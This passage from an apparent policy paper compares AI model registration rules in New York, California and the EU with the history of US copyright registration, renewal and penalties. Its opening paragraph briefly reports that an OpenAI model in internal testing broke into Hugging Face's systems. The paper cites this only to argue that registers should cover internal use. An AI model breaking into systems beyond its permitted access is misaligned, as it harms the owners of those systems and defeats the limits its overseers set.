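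Internal use looks even more like limited publication. The company chooses who may use the model, restricts the purpose and lets nobody take a copy. But an author who kept a manuscript private earned nothing from it and affected nobody. A developer can use an unreleased model to write software or do research, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still in internal testing. The exemption for limited publication also protected authors from losing a right, whereas an exemption for internal use leaves officials without information.

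The test from the King case would also fit AI badly because it depends on whether copies have left the owner's control. A chatbot with a hundred million users would count as unpublished, because the users see its answers but the company keeps the parameters. Only a model whose parameters anyone can download would clearly count as published. A better test for a regulatory register is whether the model has begun to affect people outside the company.

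The EU guidelines partly answer that question. They treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would cover a bank that trained its own model to decide loans, but a laboratory that used a model only for research could argue that its model was not covered.

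New York, by contrast, narrowed its definition of "deploy." New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature first passed, included using a frontier model, except for training or evaluation. The final definition covers only third-party access. But the registration section also covers developing and operating a model, so internal use still requires a current statement about the company, though not one about the model. New York also requires the same summaries of internal-use risk as California, normally every three months.

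McKernon and colleagues favour requiring registration before public release. The release date is easy to check, but a model could be in heavy internal use for months before anyone registered it.

### One model through three laws

Suppose New York's law is in force and a company with over $500 million in revenue plans to sell a model in America and Europe. It will spend 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The company then makes a small, cheap model by *distillation*, training it on the large model's outputs. This takes 2 × 10^24 operations, plus 1 × 10^24 for the large model to write the training text.

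| Step | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company plans both stages and begins training | Needs a current company statement, because it intends to pass 10^26 | No registration; needs a published safety framework | Must notify within two weeks of the estimate |
| Pre-training ends at 8 × 10^25 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new; the count passed 10^25 an eighth of the way through |
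| Reinforcement learning is half done, at 10^26 | The model becomes a frontier model; no filing about it | Same change of status; no filing | Still the same model |
| Internal use | Company statement must stay current; risk summaries | Risk summaries | Counts as market placement only in some cases |
| Access for outside evaluators | Not deployment | Not deployment | No express exception in the guidelines |
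| Public release | Report on the company's website | Report on the company's website | Market placement; no second notification |
| Small distilled model | Probably not a frontier model | Probably not a frontier model | No new notification |

Both states count the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A law that counted only pre-training would not cover this model. But whether the company is a frontier developer depends partly on what it intends. If it had planned only the pre-training, it would not be a frontier developer until it decided to do more.

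Now suppose that one company does the pre-training and another does the reinforcement learning, using half as much compute as the original training. The guidelines treat the second company as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it must notify the Commission separately. The American definitions of "frontier developer" depend on how much computing power "the person" used. On a literal reading, neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so the frontier model has no frontier developer. The companies could argue for that reading, though a court might well reject it.

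The small model avoids notification for a different reason. The guidelines count only the 3 × 10^24 operations used to make it and leave out the compute used to train the large "parent" model. If the Commission instead saw the small model as a later stage of the large one, the original notification would cover it, and the company would still file nothing new. New York's 2025 text would have covered the small model if its compute cost more than $5 million and the large model's cost more than $100 million, but the final act has no such clause.

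Two small models with equal abilities could have different legal status because of how they were made. If the company removes some of the large model's parameters and retrains the rest, it has modified an existing model. The earlier training then counts under all three laws, and the total training compute stays above 10^26 operations.

### The trouble with counting compute

The example's figure for reinforcement learning could be disputed. Much of that compute goes into generating the model's attempts, and the state laws do not specify whether compute used this way counts. If it made up more than half of the 4 × 10^25 and the company left it out, the company's total would fall below 10^26.

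The EU guidelines are more detailed. A company counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that it later discards. It leaves out safety testing, the training of separate models that score answers, and experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned. It may estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent.

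Reinforcement learning makes that last factor hard to estimate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU method and also counts 32 chips that only ran a model scoring the answers. The chips achieved 85 percent of their top speed in pre-training, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, and 35 percent in the first stage of reinforcement learning, plus or minus 16.5 points. With the same relative uncertainty in its reinforcement learning, the imagined company's total could be anywhere from about 1.01 to 1.39 × 10^26, and the low end would only just exceed the American threshold.

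Later training also seems to be taking a growing share of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget in small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent in one with 680 million. Frontier models are much larger, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

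A more basic weakness is that training compute leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the thresholds in the EU act, the lapsed American order and British policy, and finds that none of them accounts for this. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that does more computation during use. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction will vary by task. He still considers thresholds useful for a first screening. That limited role is less of a problem for a registry than for a law that imposes safety duties based on compute alone, provided officials can add models that fall below the threshold. The EU act lets them do so by designation, and *Training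 Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that compute was only ever one of several routes to classification under the act.

Fixed thresholds will also catch more models over time. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030 (61 and 528). These figures cover only new training runs of notable models, so a register with a separate entry for each version would grow faster. A few hundred entries would be trivial for a copyright office, which mostly files what it receives, but a heavy load for a small technical staff trying to understand each model.

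Raising the threshold would limit how many models must be registered, but legislators and officials would have to raise it repeatedly. The largest training runs were growing about 4.6-fold a year, so a fixed threshold would fall about twenty times further behind them in two years. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but the Commission had not committed to an update.

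*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a state department to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold gives developers fairly good advance notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for ability, but outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute from its ability. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, but where developers publish no details, it estimates compute from the models' test scores.

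### Registering developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that the law should cover large AI developers and stop using models as the trigger. These developers could be identified, for instance, by their yearly spending on AI research or compute.

Their main evidence is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering, whereas many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger model. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

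They also doubt that legislators can define training compute well enough to settle whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have reason to adjust how they count compute to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to spend money on auditing training runs, and the audits would make nobody safer.

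The EU guidelines, published eleven days later, show that officials can answer many of these questions, but they leave the hardest one open. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a registered model to discover a better design, then training a powerful new model with so little compute that it falls below the threshold. The guidelines exclude compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", but don't specify how to treat lessons learnt by an AI system.

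A developer is in several ways easier to register than a model. It has a legal name, an address and audited accounts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Some risks also belong to a company as a whole, such as an employee sabotaging its safety systems or a rival stealing its research methods. And dangerous abilities may appear during training, before there is a finished model to register.

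An obvious objection to a list of developers is that it contains little information about their models. A safety official who learns that a model has helped someone attack a hospital's computers needs to know which version was used, who else uses it and what tests it passed. McKernon and colleagues want a registry partly so that governments can identify the models a rule applies to, and a company's name and address don't help with that.

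New York's register has some of the faults of both approaches. It lists a developer only if the company has trained a model above the compute threshold, so all the problems of counting compute remain, and the entry still does not include the model.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because what triggers the duty to register can differ from what the entry describes. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements within their scheme could concern particular models. A law could require any company that spends above a set amount on AI development to register and list its model families, including those in internal use. The small distilled model in the example would appear on such a list however little compute it took. A new company that built something dangerous on a small budget would not have to register, so officials would have to find it some other way.

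## Penalties for not registering: American copyright from 1790 to 1989

A registration law needs a penalty for people who don't register. For almost two centuries, American copyright law relied mainly on forfeiture. An author who missed a required step could lose the copyright, or never get one, and anyone could then print the book without paying. Surviving counts of authors who did and did not file give some idea of how well such a severe penalty works.

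### What an author had to do

On 14 April 1828 Noah Webster recorded the title of his *American Dictionary of the English Language* with the clerk of the federal district court in Connecticut. *How to Reform Copyright* (Hyde, 2011) reproduces the clerk's certificate, which Webster printed on the back of the title page. The 1790 act also required him to publish the record in a newspaper for four weeks and send a copy of the dictionary to the Secretary of State. This gave him 14 years of protection. An author who was still alive near the end of that term could get another 14 years by recording and advertising the title again.

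Congress did not require the certificate, or any other notice, to appear in the book itself until 1802 (Bracha, 2008, *Commentary on the Copyright Act 1790*). It was also unclear at first what happened to an author who completed only some of the steps. The Supreme Court settled this in 1834, when it held that an author had to complete every step. The case was a dispute between Henry Wheaton, who had once published the Court's decisions, and his successor, Richard Peters, who had reissued them in shortened form. The Court sent the case back to find out whether Wheaton had delivered his copies.

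The 1831 act lengthened the first term to 28 years and kept the 14-year renewal, which an author's widow or children could now claim. It also dropped the newspaper advertisement, except for renewals. In 1870 Congress moved registration from the courts to the Library of Congress. An author had to send in a title page and a fee before publication, then two copies of the work within ten days of publication. An author who missed either step, or left the notice out of the book, still had no copyright to enforce.

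The 1909 act made the penalty depend on which step an owner missed. Publishing a work with a proper notice was now enough to start the copyright. An owner who did not then register kept his copyright but could not sue for infringement until he had filed. Owners still forfeited protection for two main failures. A work published without notice generally fell into the public domain at once, and an owner who did not file for renewal during the 28th year lost the second term of another 28 years (Reese 2015, *Optional Copyright Renewal?*).

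Works created from 1978 onwards no longer needed renewal, but a copyright notice stayed compulsory until March 1989, when the United States joined the Berne Convention. Between 1978 and 1989, an owner who had left the notice off could usually keep the copyright by registering within five years and making a reasonable effort to add the notice to copies not yet sold.

### How many authors registered

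According to Hyde, Americans published about 15,000 maps, charts and books between 1790 and 1800 and registered 779 of them, or about 5 percent. He credits the count to "one study" without naming it. The study may be Maher's *Copyright Term, Retrospective Extension, and the Copyright Law of 1790* (2002), which examined all the copyrights registered in that decade.

The 5 percent rate is a poor measure of how willing authors were to register, because many of the 15,000 works were ineligible for copyright. The act protected only citizens and residents of the United States, so the many British books that American printers reprinted did not qualify. Hyde's examples of unregistered works include newspapers, whose eligibility was doubtful. If half of the 15,000 works were eligible, the registration rate was about 10 percent, and if a fifth were, it was 26 percent.

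The figure of 779 may also be too low. *Counting Copyright Registrations Before 1870* (2020), a post by the copyright scholar Zvi Rosen on Mostly IP History, lists gaps in the surviving records, including Connecticut's before 1804 and Maryland's before 1831.

Even so, most authors probably did without copyright. The act let them register works already in print in 1790, but Maher found that these made up a very small share of the decade's 779 registrations. The summary of his article puts the share at less than 0.058 percent, which would be less than one work. The figure may be a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, in which case the share was under 5.8 percent, or at most about 45 works.

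The people who did register seem to have chosen works likely to sell for years. Rosen summarizes Ruth Shaw Leonard's older study of the 342 registrations made in Massachusetts from 1800 to 1809. They included 53 works of theology, 50 of sacred music and 32 on the English language, but only eight of fiction and five of poetry. Authors filed 180 of them, and printers, publishers and booksellers filed 135.

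Rosen and Schwinn's *An Empirical Study of 225 Years of Copyright Registrations* (2020) is the best source for the years after 1800. They compiled yearly totals from 1790 onwards. No one had tabulated the registrations before 1870, so they estimated them from the number of pages in the court clerks' ledgers. A guide to the microfilm listed 140,088 pages, and Rosen found 849 more elsewhere. Clerks usually wrote one registration to a page, sometimes two, so the result is consistent with a 1939 official estimate of 150,000.

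Registrations rose after the 1831 act, and Rosen had expected the lighter paperwork to explain part of the rise. But once he and Schwinn controlled for the longer term of protection, the act had no significant further effect. Because the two changes took effect together, no statistical model can separate their effects with much confidence. Still, the result suggests that authors cared more about the benefits of registration than about the trouble of filing.

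Copyright registrations, including renewals, rose from 12,688 in 1871 to 121,141 in 1909 and 452,702 in 1977, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Registrations, 1870–2002*. Rosen and Schwinn found that registrations responded strongly to growth in population and the economy before 1909 and only weakly afterwards. The timing fits the 1909 change in the law, which let authors get a copyright without registering.

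About a fifth of those who entered a title between 1878 and 1896 did not send in the finished work, according to Mostly IP History's *Counting Copyright Registrations 1870-1909* (2020). Some of these works were never published. In other cases the author paid the fee and published the work, but lost the copyright by forgetting to mail two copies.

### How many owners renewed

Renewal is a better test of how people respond to forfeiture. Every owner who had to renew had already registered, so it is clear who was eligible. The fee was also small, at 50 cents until 1928 and $2 for most of the 1950s.

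Barbara Ringer, a Copyright Office lawyer who later headed the office, made the best-known count of copyright renewals in a 1960 study for Congress. She compared the works registered in the year to June 1932 with the renewals made 28 years later. Owners had renewed about 15 percent of the works overall, but 35 percent of the music and only 7 percent of the books.

The 7 percent figure is misleading. Wilkin (2017), in *How Large Is the “Public Domain”?*, traces it to 3,942 renewals out of 57,065 registrations in a class the Copyright Office called "books". Most of the class were pamphlets, leaflets and contributions to newspapers and magazines, and only 13,460 entries were what the office called "books proper".

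In *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, Carlstone and colleagues (2018) sampled 1,038 entries from the catalogue's pamphlet volume and found 252 advertisements and 216 product manuals. These belonged to the same legal class as books such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. When they compared renewals with books proper, the renewal rate rose to between 26 and 33 percent, while the rate for the pamphlet volume was about 2 percent.

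The New York Public Library later converted four decades of the printed catalogue into data. Its *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) reports a renewal rate of 18 percent for books registered in 1923. The rate peaked at 35 percent for books registered in 1942 and was 26 percent for those registered in 1952. For later years the catalogue mixed books with pamphlets, so the library assumed a rate of 27 percent.

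*Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (Landes and Posner 2003) covers the longest period and reports that owners renewed fewer than 11 percent of copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964. The yearly renewal rate rose from 3 percent in 1914 to 22 percent in 1991, the last year before Congress made renewal automatic.

| Count | Works covered | Share renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ringer | All works registered in the year to June 1932 | 15% |
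| Ringer | Music, same year | 35% |
| Ringer | "Books", including pamphlets and articles, same year | 7% |
| Carlstone and colleagues | Books proper, 1931–33 | 26–33% |
| NYPL | Books, 1923–63 (partly estimated) | 25% |
| Landes and Posner | All works, 1883–1964 | Under 11% |
| Landes and Posner | Music, renewals due 1937–69 | 32% |
| Landes and Posner | Books and pamphlets, same years | 8% |
| Landes and Posner | Graphic arts, same years | 3% |

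Landes and Posner use these rates to estimate how fast copyrights lose their value. If owners registered REG works and renewed REN of them 28 years later, the yearly rate of loss δ satisfies

REN = REG × e^(−28δ), so δ = ln(REG / REN) / 28.

Owners renewed 22 percent of the works registered in 1962, which gives a loss of 5.4 percent a year and an average commercial life (1/δ) of 18.5 years. For works registered in 1886, the renewal rate was 3.3 percent, which gives a loss of 12.2 percent a year and an average life of about eight years.

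The formula assumes that owners who did not renew had nothing worth renewing, so it cannot be used to estimate how many forgot. Landes and Posner admit that some lapses were probably oversights. They suggest that corporate owners would give a cleaner measure, but had no separate data on them.

### A filter or a trap

Scholars draw opposite lessons from this history. Sprigman argues that formalities balanced rewards for authors against public access to their work, because owners claimed the works that were worth something and the rest went into the public domain. Hyde reports Sprigman's calculation that the average copyright in the twentieth century lasted only about 32 years, although the law offered 56 or more.

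Others see forfeiture as a trap. The law professor John Kernochan called it "barbaric in its impact" because a small mistake could wipe out the value of years of work. Ginsburg adds that in practice such rules hurt individual creators far more than companies.

Access to good legal advice did not always prevent missed filings. Phenomenal World's *Copyright Humanism* (2019), an essay that quotes Kernochan, describes how the Harvard Law Review Association tried to assert its copyright in the *Bluebook*, a guide to legal citation, against a free competitor. The association, run by some of the country's best law students, had never renewed the copyright in the tenth edition, although the filing cost only a few dollars.

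Much of the data supports the filter explanation. Owners renewed a third of their music, which people go on performing and recording, but only 3 percent of graphic art, which was largely advertising layouts and fabric designs. The wartime data also supports it. According to the NYPL figures, the number of books registered fell by about a quarter between 1940 and 1942. The number that owners later renewed fell by only 4 percent, while the number they let lapse fell by 35 percent. The books that went unpublished or unregistered in wartime were apparently the kind that nobody would have renewed.

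The share of lapses that were mistakes is harder to estimate, but it can be done roughly. Landes and Posner cite a count showing that only 174 of the 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930 were still in print in 2001, which implies that the books lost value at 5.7 percent a year. Their own renewal data for 1930 gave 8.9 percent, and they suspected that pamphlets explained the gap. The NYPL count leaves out most pamphlets and found a renewal rate of just under 18 percent for 1930, which implies a loss of 6.2 percent a year by the same formula.

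If books did lose value at 5.7 percent a year, about 202 of every 1,000 registered in 1930 would still have been worth something when renewal came due. Owners renewed about 178, so the other 24 would have lapsed by mistake. On these figures, Sprigman's filter worked correctly in 97 percent of the 822 lapses, but about one valuable book in eight lost its copyright. The true number of mistakes was probably higher. Keeping a book in print costs far more than renewing its copyright, so many out-of-print books must still have been worth the $2 renewal fee.

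Sprigman is therefore arguing about the number of works that lapsed, and Kernochan about the value of the few that lapsed by accident, so neither the low renewal rate nor the handful of painful cases settles the dispute. Ginsburg's point about individuals is plausible, since a company is more likely to have somebody whose job is to watch for deadlines. But none of these counts separates individual owners from companies, and the best-known victims were organizations.

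The timing of a formality also matters a great deal. Research libraries have checked the copyright status of several hundred thousand digitized American books, and Wilkin gives their results for 1932. Of 5,004 volumes, the reviewers placed 2,759 in the public domain because no one had renewed the copyright, and only 67 because the publisher had left out the notice. Both failures carried the same penalty, but publishers printed the notice as a routine part of making the book, while renewal fell due 28 years later, when the author might be dead, the publisher out of business and the book forgotten.

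### What carries over to frontier developers

Low registration rates among authors are a bad guide to what AI developers will do. Rates were low because thousands of people decided, one work at a time, that copyright was not worth the bother. Landes and Posner estimate that raising the registration fee by a quarter cut registrations by about 5 percent, although the fee averaged only about $20 in 2000 dollars. A fee that small will not influence a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. There are also few enough of these companies that an official could contact each one directly.

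The copyright notice that publishers printed in their books is a closer comparison. Adding it was a small task for an established business whose staff were already preparing a release, and barely 1 percent of the 1932 volumes lacked it. If a model registry collected filings at a similar moment, such as the start of a large training run or a public launch, it would be reasonable to expect most developers to file on time.

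But publishers wanted the copyright protection that the notice gave them. A developer that notifies the European Commission takes on heavier duties, so one that stays off the list will probably do so deliberately, relying on lawyers who have found a narrow reading of the threshold. Copyright history has little to offer on that kind of evasion, because forfeiture could punish only people who wanted the right they stood to lose.

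The *Bluebook* is a better warning about later filings. A developer in New York could easily miss the two-yearly renewal, or fail to refile when a new trading name, a new office or an investor who crosses five percent makes the old statement wrong, and the person who prepared it may have left. For a modern copyright renewal, Reese suggests a six-month grace period, extra time for owners with a good excuse, and automatic reminders, all of which would suit this problem well. Patent and trademark law already allow six months' grace on some deadlines, usually for an additional fee.

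Forfeiture had a practical advantage over fines because the state did not have to enforce it. A publisher sued for copying a book had a strong reason to look for a missing notice or a lapsed renewal, since finding one could win the case. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, because its section on penalties, New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), creates no right for private parties to sue. A rival that notices a gap in the register can only report it to the authorities, who may not act.

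### How large the AI penalties are

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day adds up to $365,000 over a full year. That is at most 0.073 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and less than 0.004 percent for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

The state may be able to ask for more. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, and the act makes the daily penalty "in addition to any other penalty." A company could reply that the legislature meant the daily penalty to be the only one for not filing, because it wrote a specific penalty for that. If the attorney general won that argument, a first year without registration could cost $1,365,000, which is under 0.3 percent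 of the smallest company's revenue.

The table compares these sums with the penalties in the other schemes, for a company just above New York's revenue threshold and another twenty times larger.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.004% |
| New York, attorney general, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
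| New York, attorney general, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| European Union, model provider | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |
| China, algorithm filing | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| United States, reporting duty revoked in 2025 | $10,000, and up to a year in prison | 0.002% | 0.0001% |

The European maximum is about 41 times New York's yearly total for the smaller company and more than 800 times for the larger one. It is the only one of these fines that increases with the company's size. The two smallest fines come with other penalties that a rich company would fear more, which are an order to stop updating a service in China and a prison sentence in the United States.

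Whatever its size relative to a company's revenue, a fine also has to exceed what the company gains by not filing. In New York most developers would gain almost nothing, because the form requires little secret information and an unregistered company that is caught still owes its share of the office's costs. Even a modest penalty may be enough for them. The exception is a private company that does not want to name its investors, which could be willing to pay $365,000 a year to keep them secret. But it would also be breaking the act's ban on operating a frontier model without a current statement, and large customers may not want to depend on a supplier that is breaking the law.

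In Europe, a developer that avoids notification may also avoid, for a time, the cost of complying with the duties that follow, so a fixed fine the size of New York's would do little to deter it. The Commission can also send a company a formal request for information, and Stan reports that refusing to answer is an offence in its own right.

### Whether severe penalties would last

American judges and legislators spent much of the twentieth century making forfeiture less severe. Judges stretched definitions, as when they held that Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech was unpublished. Congress changed the statutes. The 1909 act forgave an accidental omission of the notice from particular copies, the 1976 act gave owners five years to correct a more general omission, and a 1992 law made renewal automatic for copyrights that still needed it. Congress later restored copyright in many foreign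 works that had lost it through a missing notice or renewal.

However, authors did not get relief until the 1909 act, 75 years after the strict ruling against Wheaton. Congress granted it because the people who suffered were sympathetic and the punishment was out of proportion to the mistake. A frontier developer facing a penalty would attract less sympathy than a novelist's widow, but it can afford far better lobbyists and lawyers.

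New York began softening the RAISE Act's penalties before the law took effect. The version in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) allowed the attorney general to seek up to $10 million for breaking the act's main safety rules. The final text cut the cap for a first violation to $1 million, which is also California's maximum, according to FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

Officials can soften a penalty without changing the law by seldom using it. The European fine is a maximum, and a developer that notifies a month late and then cooperates will probably pay far less than 3 percent of its turnover, if anything. That discretion is a strength, because the Commission can keep the largest fines for companies that hide a model. Copyright forfeiture allowed no such discretion, so an owner who renewed a day late lost as much as one who never tried to renew.

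The AI penalty closest to forfeiture is a ban on using an unregistered model, which Hadfield and colleagues propose and New York's act contains in a weaker form. If a hospital and several thousand businesses depended on a model, no official would want to switch it off just because its developer had failed to report a new address. A judge asked to approve the order would try hard to find a reason to treat the old statement as current. A ban would be more credible if the law reserved it for developers that still refuse to file after a warning and a fine.

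## Rewards and market access for those who register

A law can also get people to register by rewarding them. American copyright has relied mainly on rewards since 1978, when registration became optional. An owner who never registers keeps the copyright but may not be able to afford to enforce it.

### What registration adds to a copyright

Under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of an American work must register it before suing anyone for infringement. Courts long disagreed about whether applying was enough. The news organization Fourth Estate sued Wall-Street.com for keeping its articles online after cancelling their licence, but the Copyright Office had not yet acted on Fourth Estate's applications. In *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that a work is registered only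 once the office has acted. Once the work is registered, the owner can also claim for earlier copying. An owner whose application is refused may still sue, so the office can only delay a suit.

Under section 412 of the U.S. Copyright Act, a copyright owner who registered before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication, can ask for *statutory damages*, which a court may award without proof of any loss. These are normally at least $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. The court can also order the infringer to pay the owner's legal fees. An owner who registered later can recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits, and has to prove them.

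Section 410(c) makes a registered owner's case easier to prove. If the owner registers within five years of first publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, unless the other side shows otherwise. If the owner registers later, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

For a writer without much money, section 412 usually matters most. The Authors Guild (2026) gives free legal advice to its members, more than 17,000 American writers. It regularly sees authors who cannot sue over plain copying of their work because the legal fees would far exceed any loss they could prove.

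### Who responds to the rewards

Between 1978 and 2012, the share of copyright registrations that came from the busiest 1 percent of registrants rose from slightly above 30 percent to the mid-40s. These figures come from slides for a 2015 lecture by the law professor Robert Brauneis, reproduced in Mostly IP History's *The Landscape of Copyright Registration 1978-2012* (2023). The rising share may mean that companies with copyright departments respond to the rewards of registration more reliably than individuals do. But large companies may simply have published more, and the slides are not enough to separate the two explanations.

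The law professor Pamela Samuelson thinks the rewards are too weak. In *Comments of Pamela Samuelson*, sent to the Department of Commerce in January 2014, she argued that owners register only a small percentage of eligible works. The Copyright Office recorded only 10,298 transfers of ownership in fiscal 2011. It registered about 670,000 works that year, 48 percent more than in 1977, but the American population had grown by about 42 percent in the meantime, and personal computers and the internet had made it far easier to write and publish.

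But a low registration rate does not prove that the rewards fail. Copyright now covers every email and office memo, and a group of copyright professionals convened by Samuelson acknowledged that most such works have little or no commercial value. Nobody needs a government record of who owns them. The group still wanted a stronger incentive to register, because people who want to reuse a work often can't find its owner. It proposed reducing the legal risk of using unregistered works without putting them in the public domain.

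Fees also affect whether small registrants register. In 2026 the Copyright Office proposed abolishing its $45 application for a single work by one author, which would have left those authors with an $85 form. The Authors Guild surveyed members who had registered something in the past ten years, and 30 percent said the change would stop them from registering in future. Another 31 percent were unsure. These figures may overstate the effect, because members chose whether to respond and people who dislike a fee have reason to exaggerate its effect.

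The office sent Congress a revised schedule in July that would raise registration fees by 43 percent, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026). If registrants are still as sensitive to price as Landes and Posner estimated, that increase would cut registrations by about 8 percent.

### Preregistration and the unreleased film

In 2005 Congress created preregistration, a new formality for unreleased works. Oliar and Matich, in *Copyright Preregistration*, trace it to the leak of the film *Hulk*. In 2003 somebody put a copy online two weeks before the premiere, with most of the special effects missing, and viewers spread the word that the film looked terrible. Universal, like other studios, registered films only after they opened, so it could not sue immediately. The Copyright Office registered *Hulk* on the day Universal applied, but Universal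 could not get statutory damages for copying that had already begun.

The film and music industries asked Congress to drop the registration requirement for leaks of this kind. The Copyright Office's general counsel feared that one exception would lead to others and offered preregistration as a compromise. An owner fills in a short online form and pays a fee ($115 at the time of the study, compared with $35 for full registration), but does not send in the work. The owner can then sue over a leak immediately and claim statutory damages for copying that starts after the filing.

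Oliar and Matich examined all 6,086 preregistrations from November 2005 to the end of 2012 and interviewed some of the people involved. The industries that had lobbied for a remedy used preregistration surprisingly little. The major record labels preregistered four albums, and the six largest publishers preregistered fourteen books. Film studios used it more, but still preregistered only 49 of the 70 top-grossing films of 2006 to 2012.

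Most users of preregistration were individuals, small businesses and others who filed once. Some filed after a leak or business dispute had begun, although Congress had meant preregistration as a precaution. Owners later completed a full registration for only 41 percent of the works, or 27 percent if two unusually heavy users are excluded. Oliar and Matich think most of the works that were never fully registered were failed projects that their owners abandoned.

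Owners were reluctant to preregister partly because they had to file a second time. An owner who preregisters must register fully within three months of publication, or within one month of learning of an infringement if that comes first. If the owner misses the deadline, a court must dismiss any suit over copying that began before the work came out or in the two months afterwards. An owner who preregisters and then forgets to register can therefore end up worse off than one who never preregistered. Some small studios, and one major television studio with its own copyright department, told the researchers that they did not preregister for this reason.

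A model registry that required a short notice before training and a full entry later could have the same problem. If a company that gives notice but misses the second deadline faces a larger penalty than one that gave no notice, lawyers will advise against giving notice. The penalty for a late second filing should therefore be smaller than the penalty for filing nothing.

### The Bartz settlement

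The largest recent test of these rewards was a case against the AI developer Anthropic, which had downloaded about seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He refused to extend that ruling to the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion before trial.

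The settlement covered a book only if it had an ISBN or ASIN (the standard book number or Amazon's equivalent) and its owner had registered the copyright within five years of first publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the five-year limit follows the presumption of validity in section 410(c) and the second requirement follows section 412.

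Suppose an American author published a book in January 2018 and Anthropic downloaded it in July 2022. The first five rows of the table show how the date of registration would change the author's position. The last row concerns another book, published in January 2015 and included in the same download.

| Registration | Can the owner sue? | Statutory damages and legal fees? | Presumption that the copyright is valid? | In the settlement? |
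|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| June 2023 | Yes | No | Judge decides | No |
| Never | No | No | No | No |
| Older book, January 2021 | Yes | Yes | Judge decides | No |

The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 percent of the number of copies that Anthropic downloaded. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), a page of answers to common questions, notes that the seven million copies included duplicates, foreign editions and books without a standard number, as well as books that owners registered late or never. No published count separates these groups, so the 7 percent figure does not show how many authors failed to register. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, describes foreign and unregistered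 works together as the vast majority of what Anthropic took.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) overruled every objection to the registration conditions because registration let all the owners claim statutory damages together and gave the court certificates that it could presume correct. Owners of excluded books kept their claims and could sue separately, so the exclusion was much milder than the old forfeiture of copyright, but few of those owners could afford to sue.

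Statutory damages gave the registered owners enormous bargaining power. At $150,000 for each of the 482,460 works, Anthropic's theoretical liability was about $72 billion. If each owner could have proved only one lost $20 sale, the total would have been under $10 million. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works. Registering a book costs less than $100, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) relays a calculation that each claimed work would bring about $3,127 after legal fees and costs, usually split between author and publisher.

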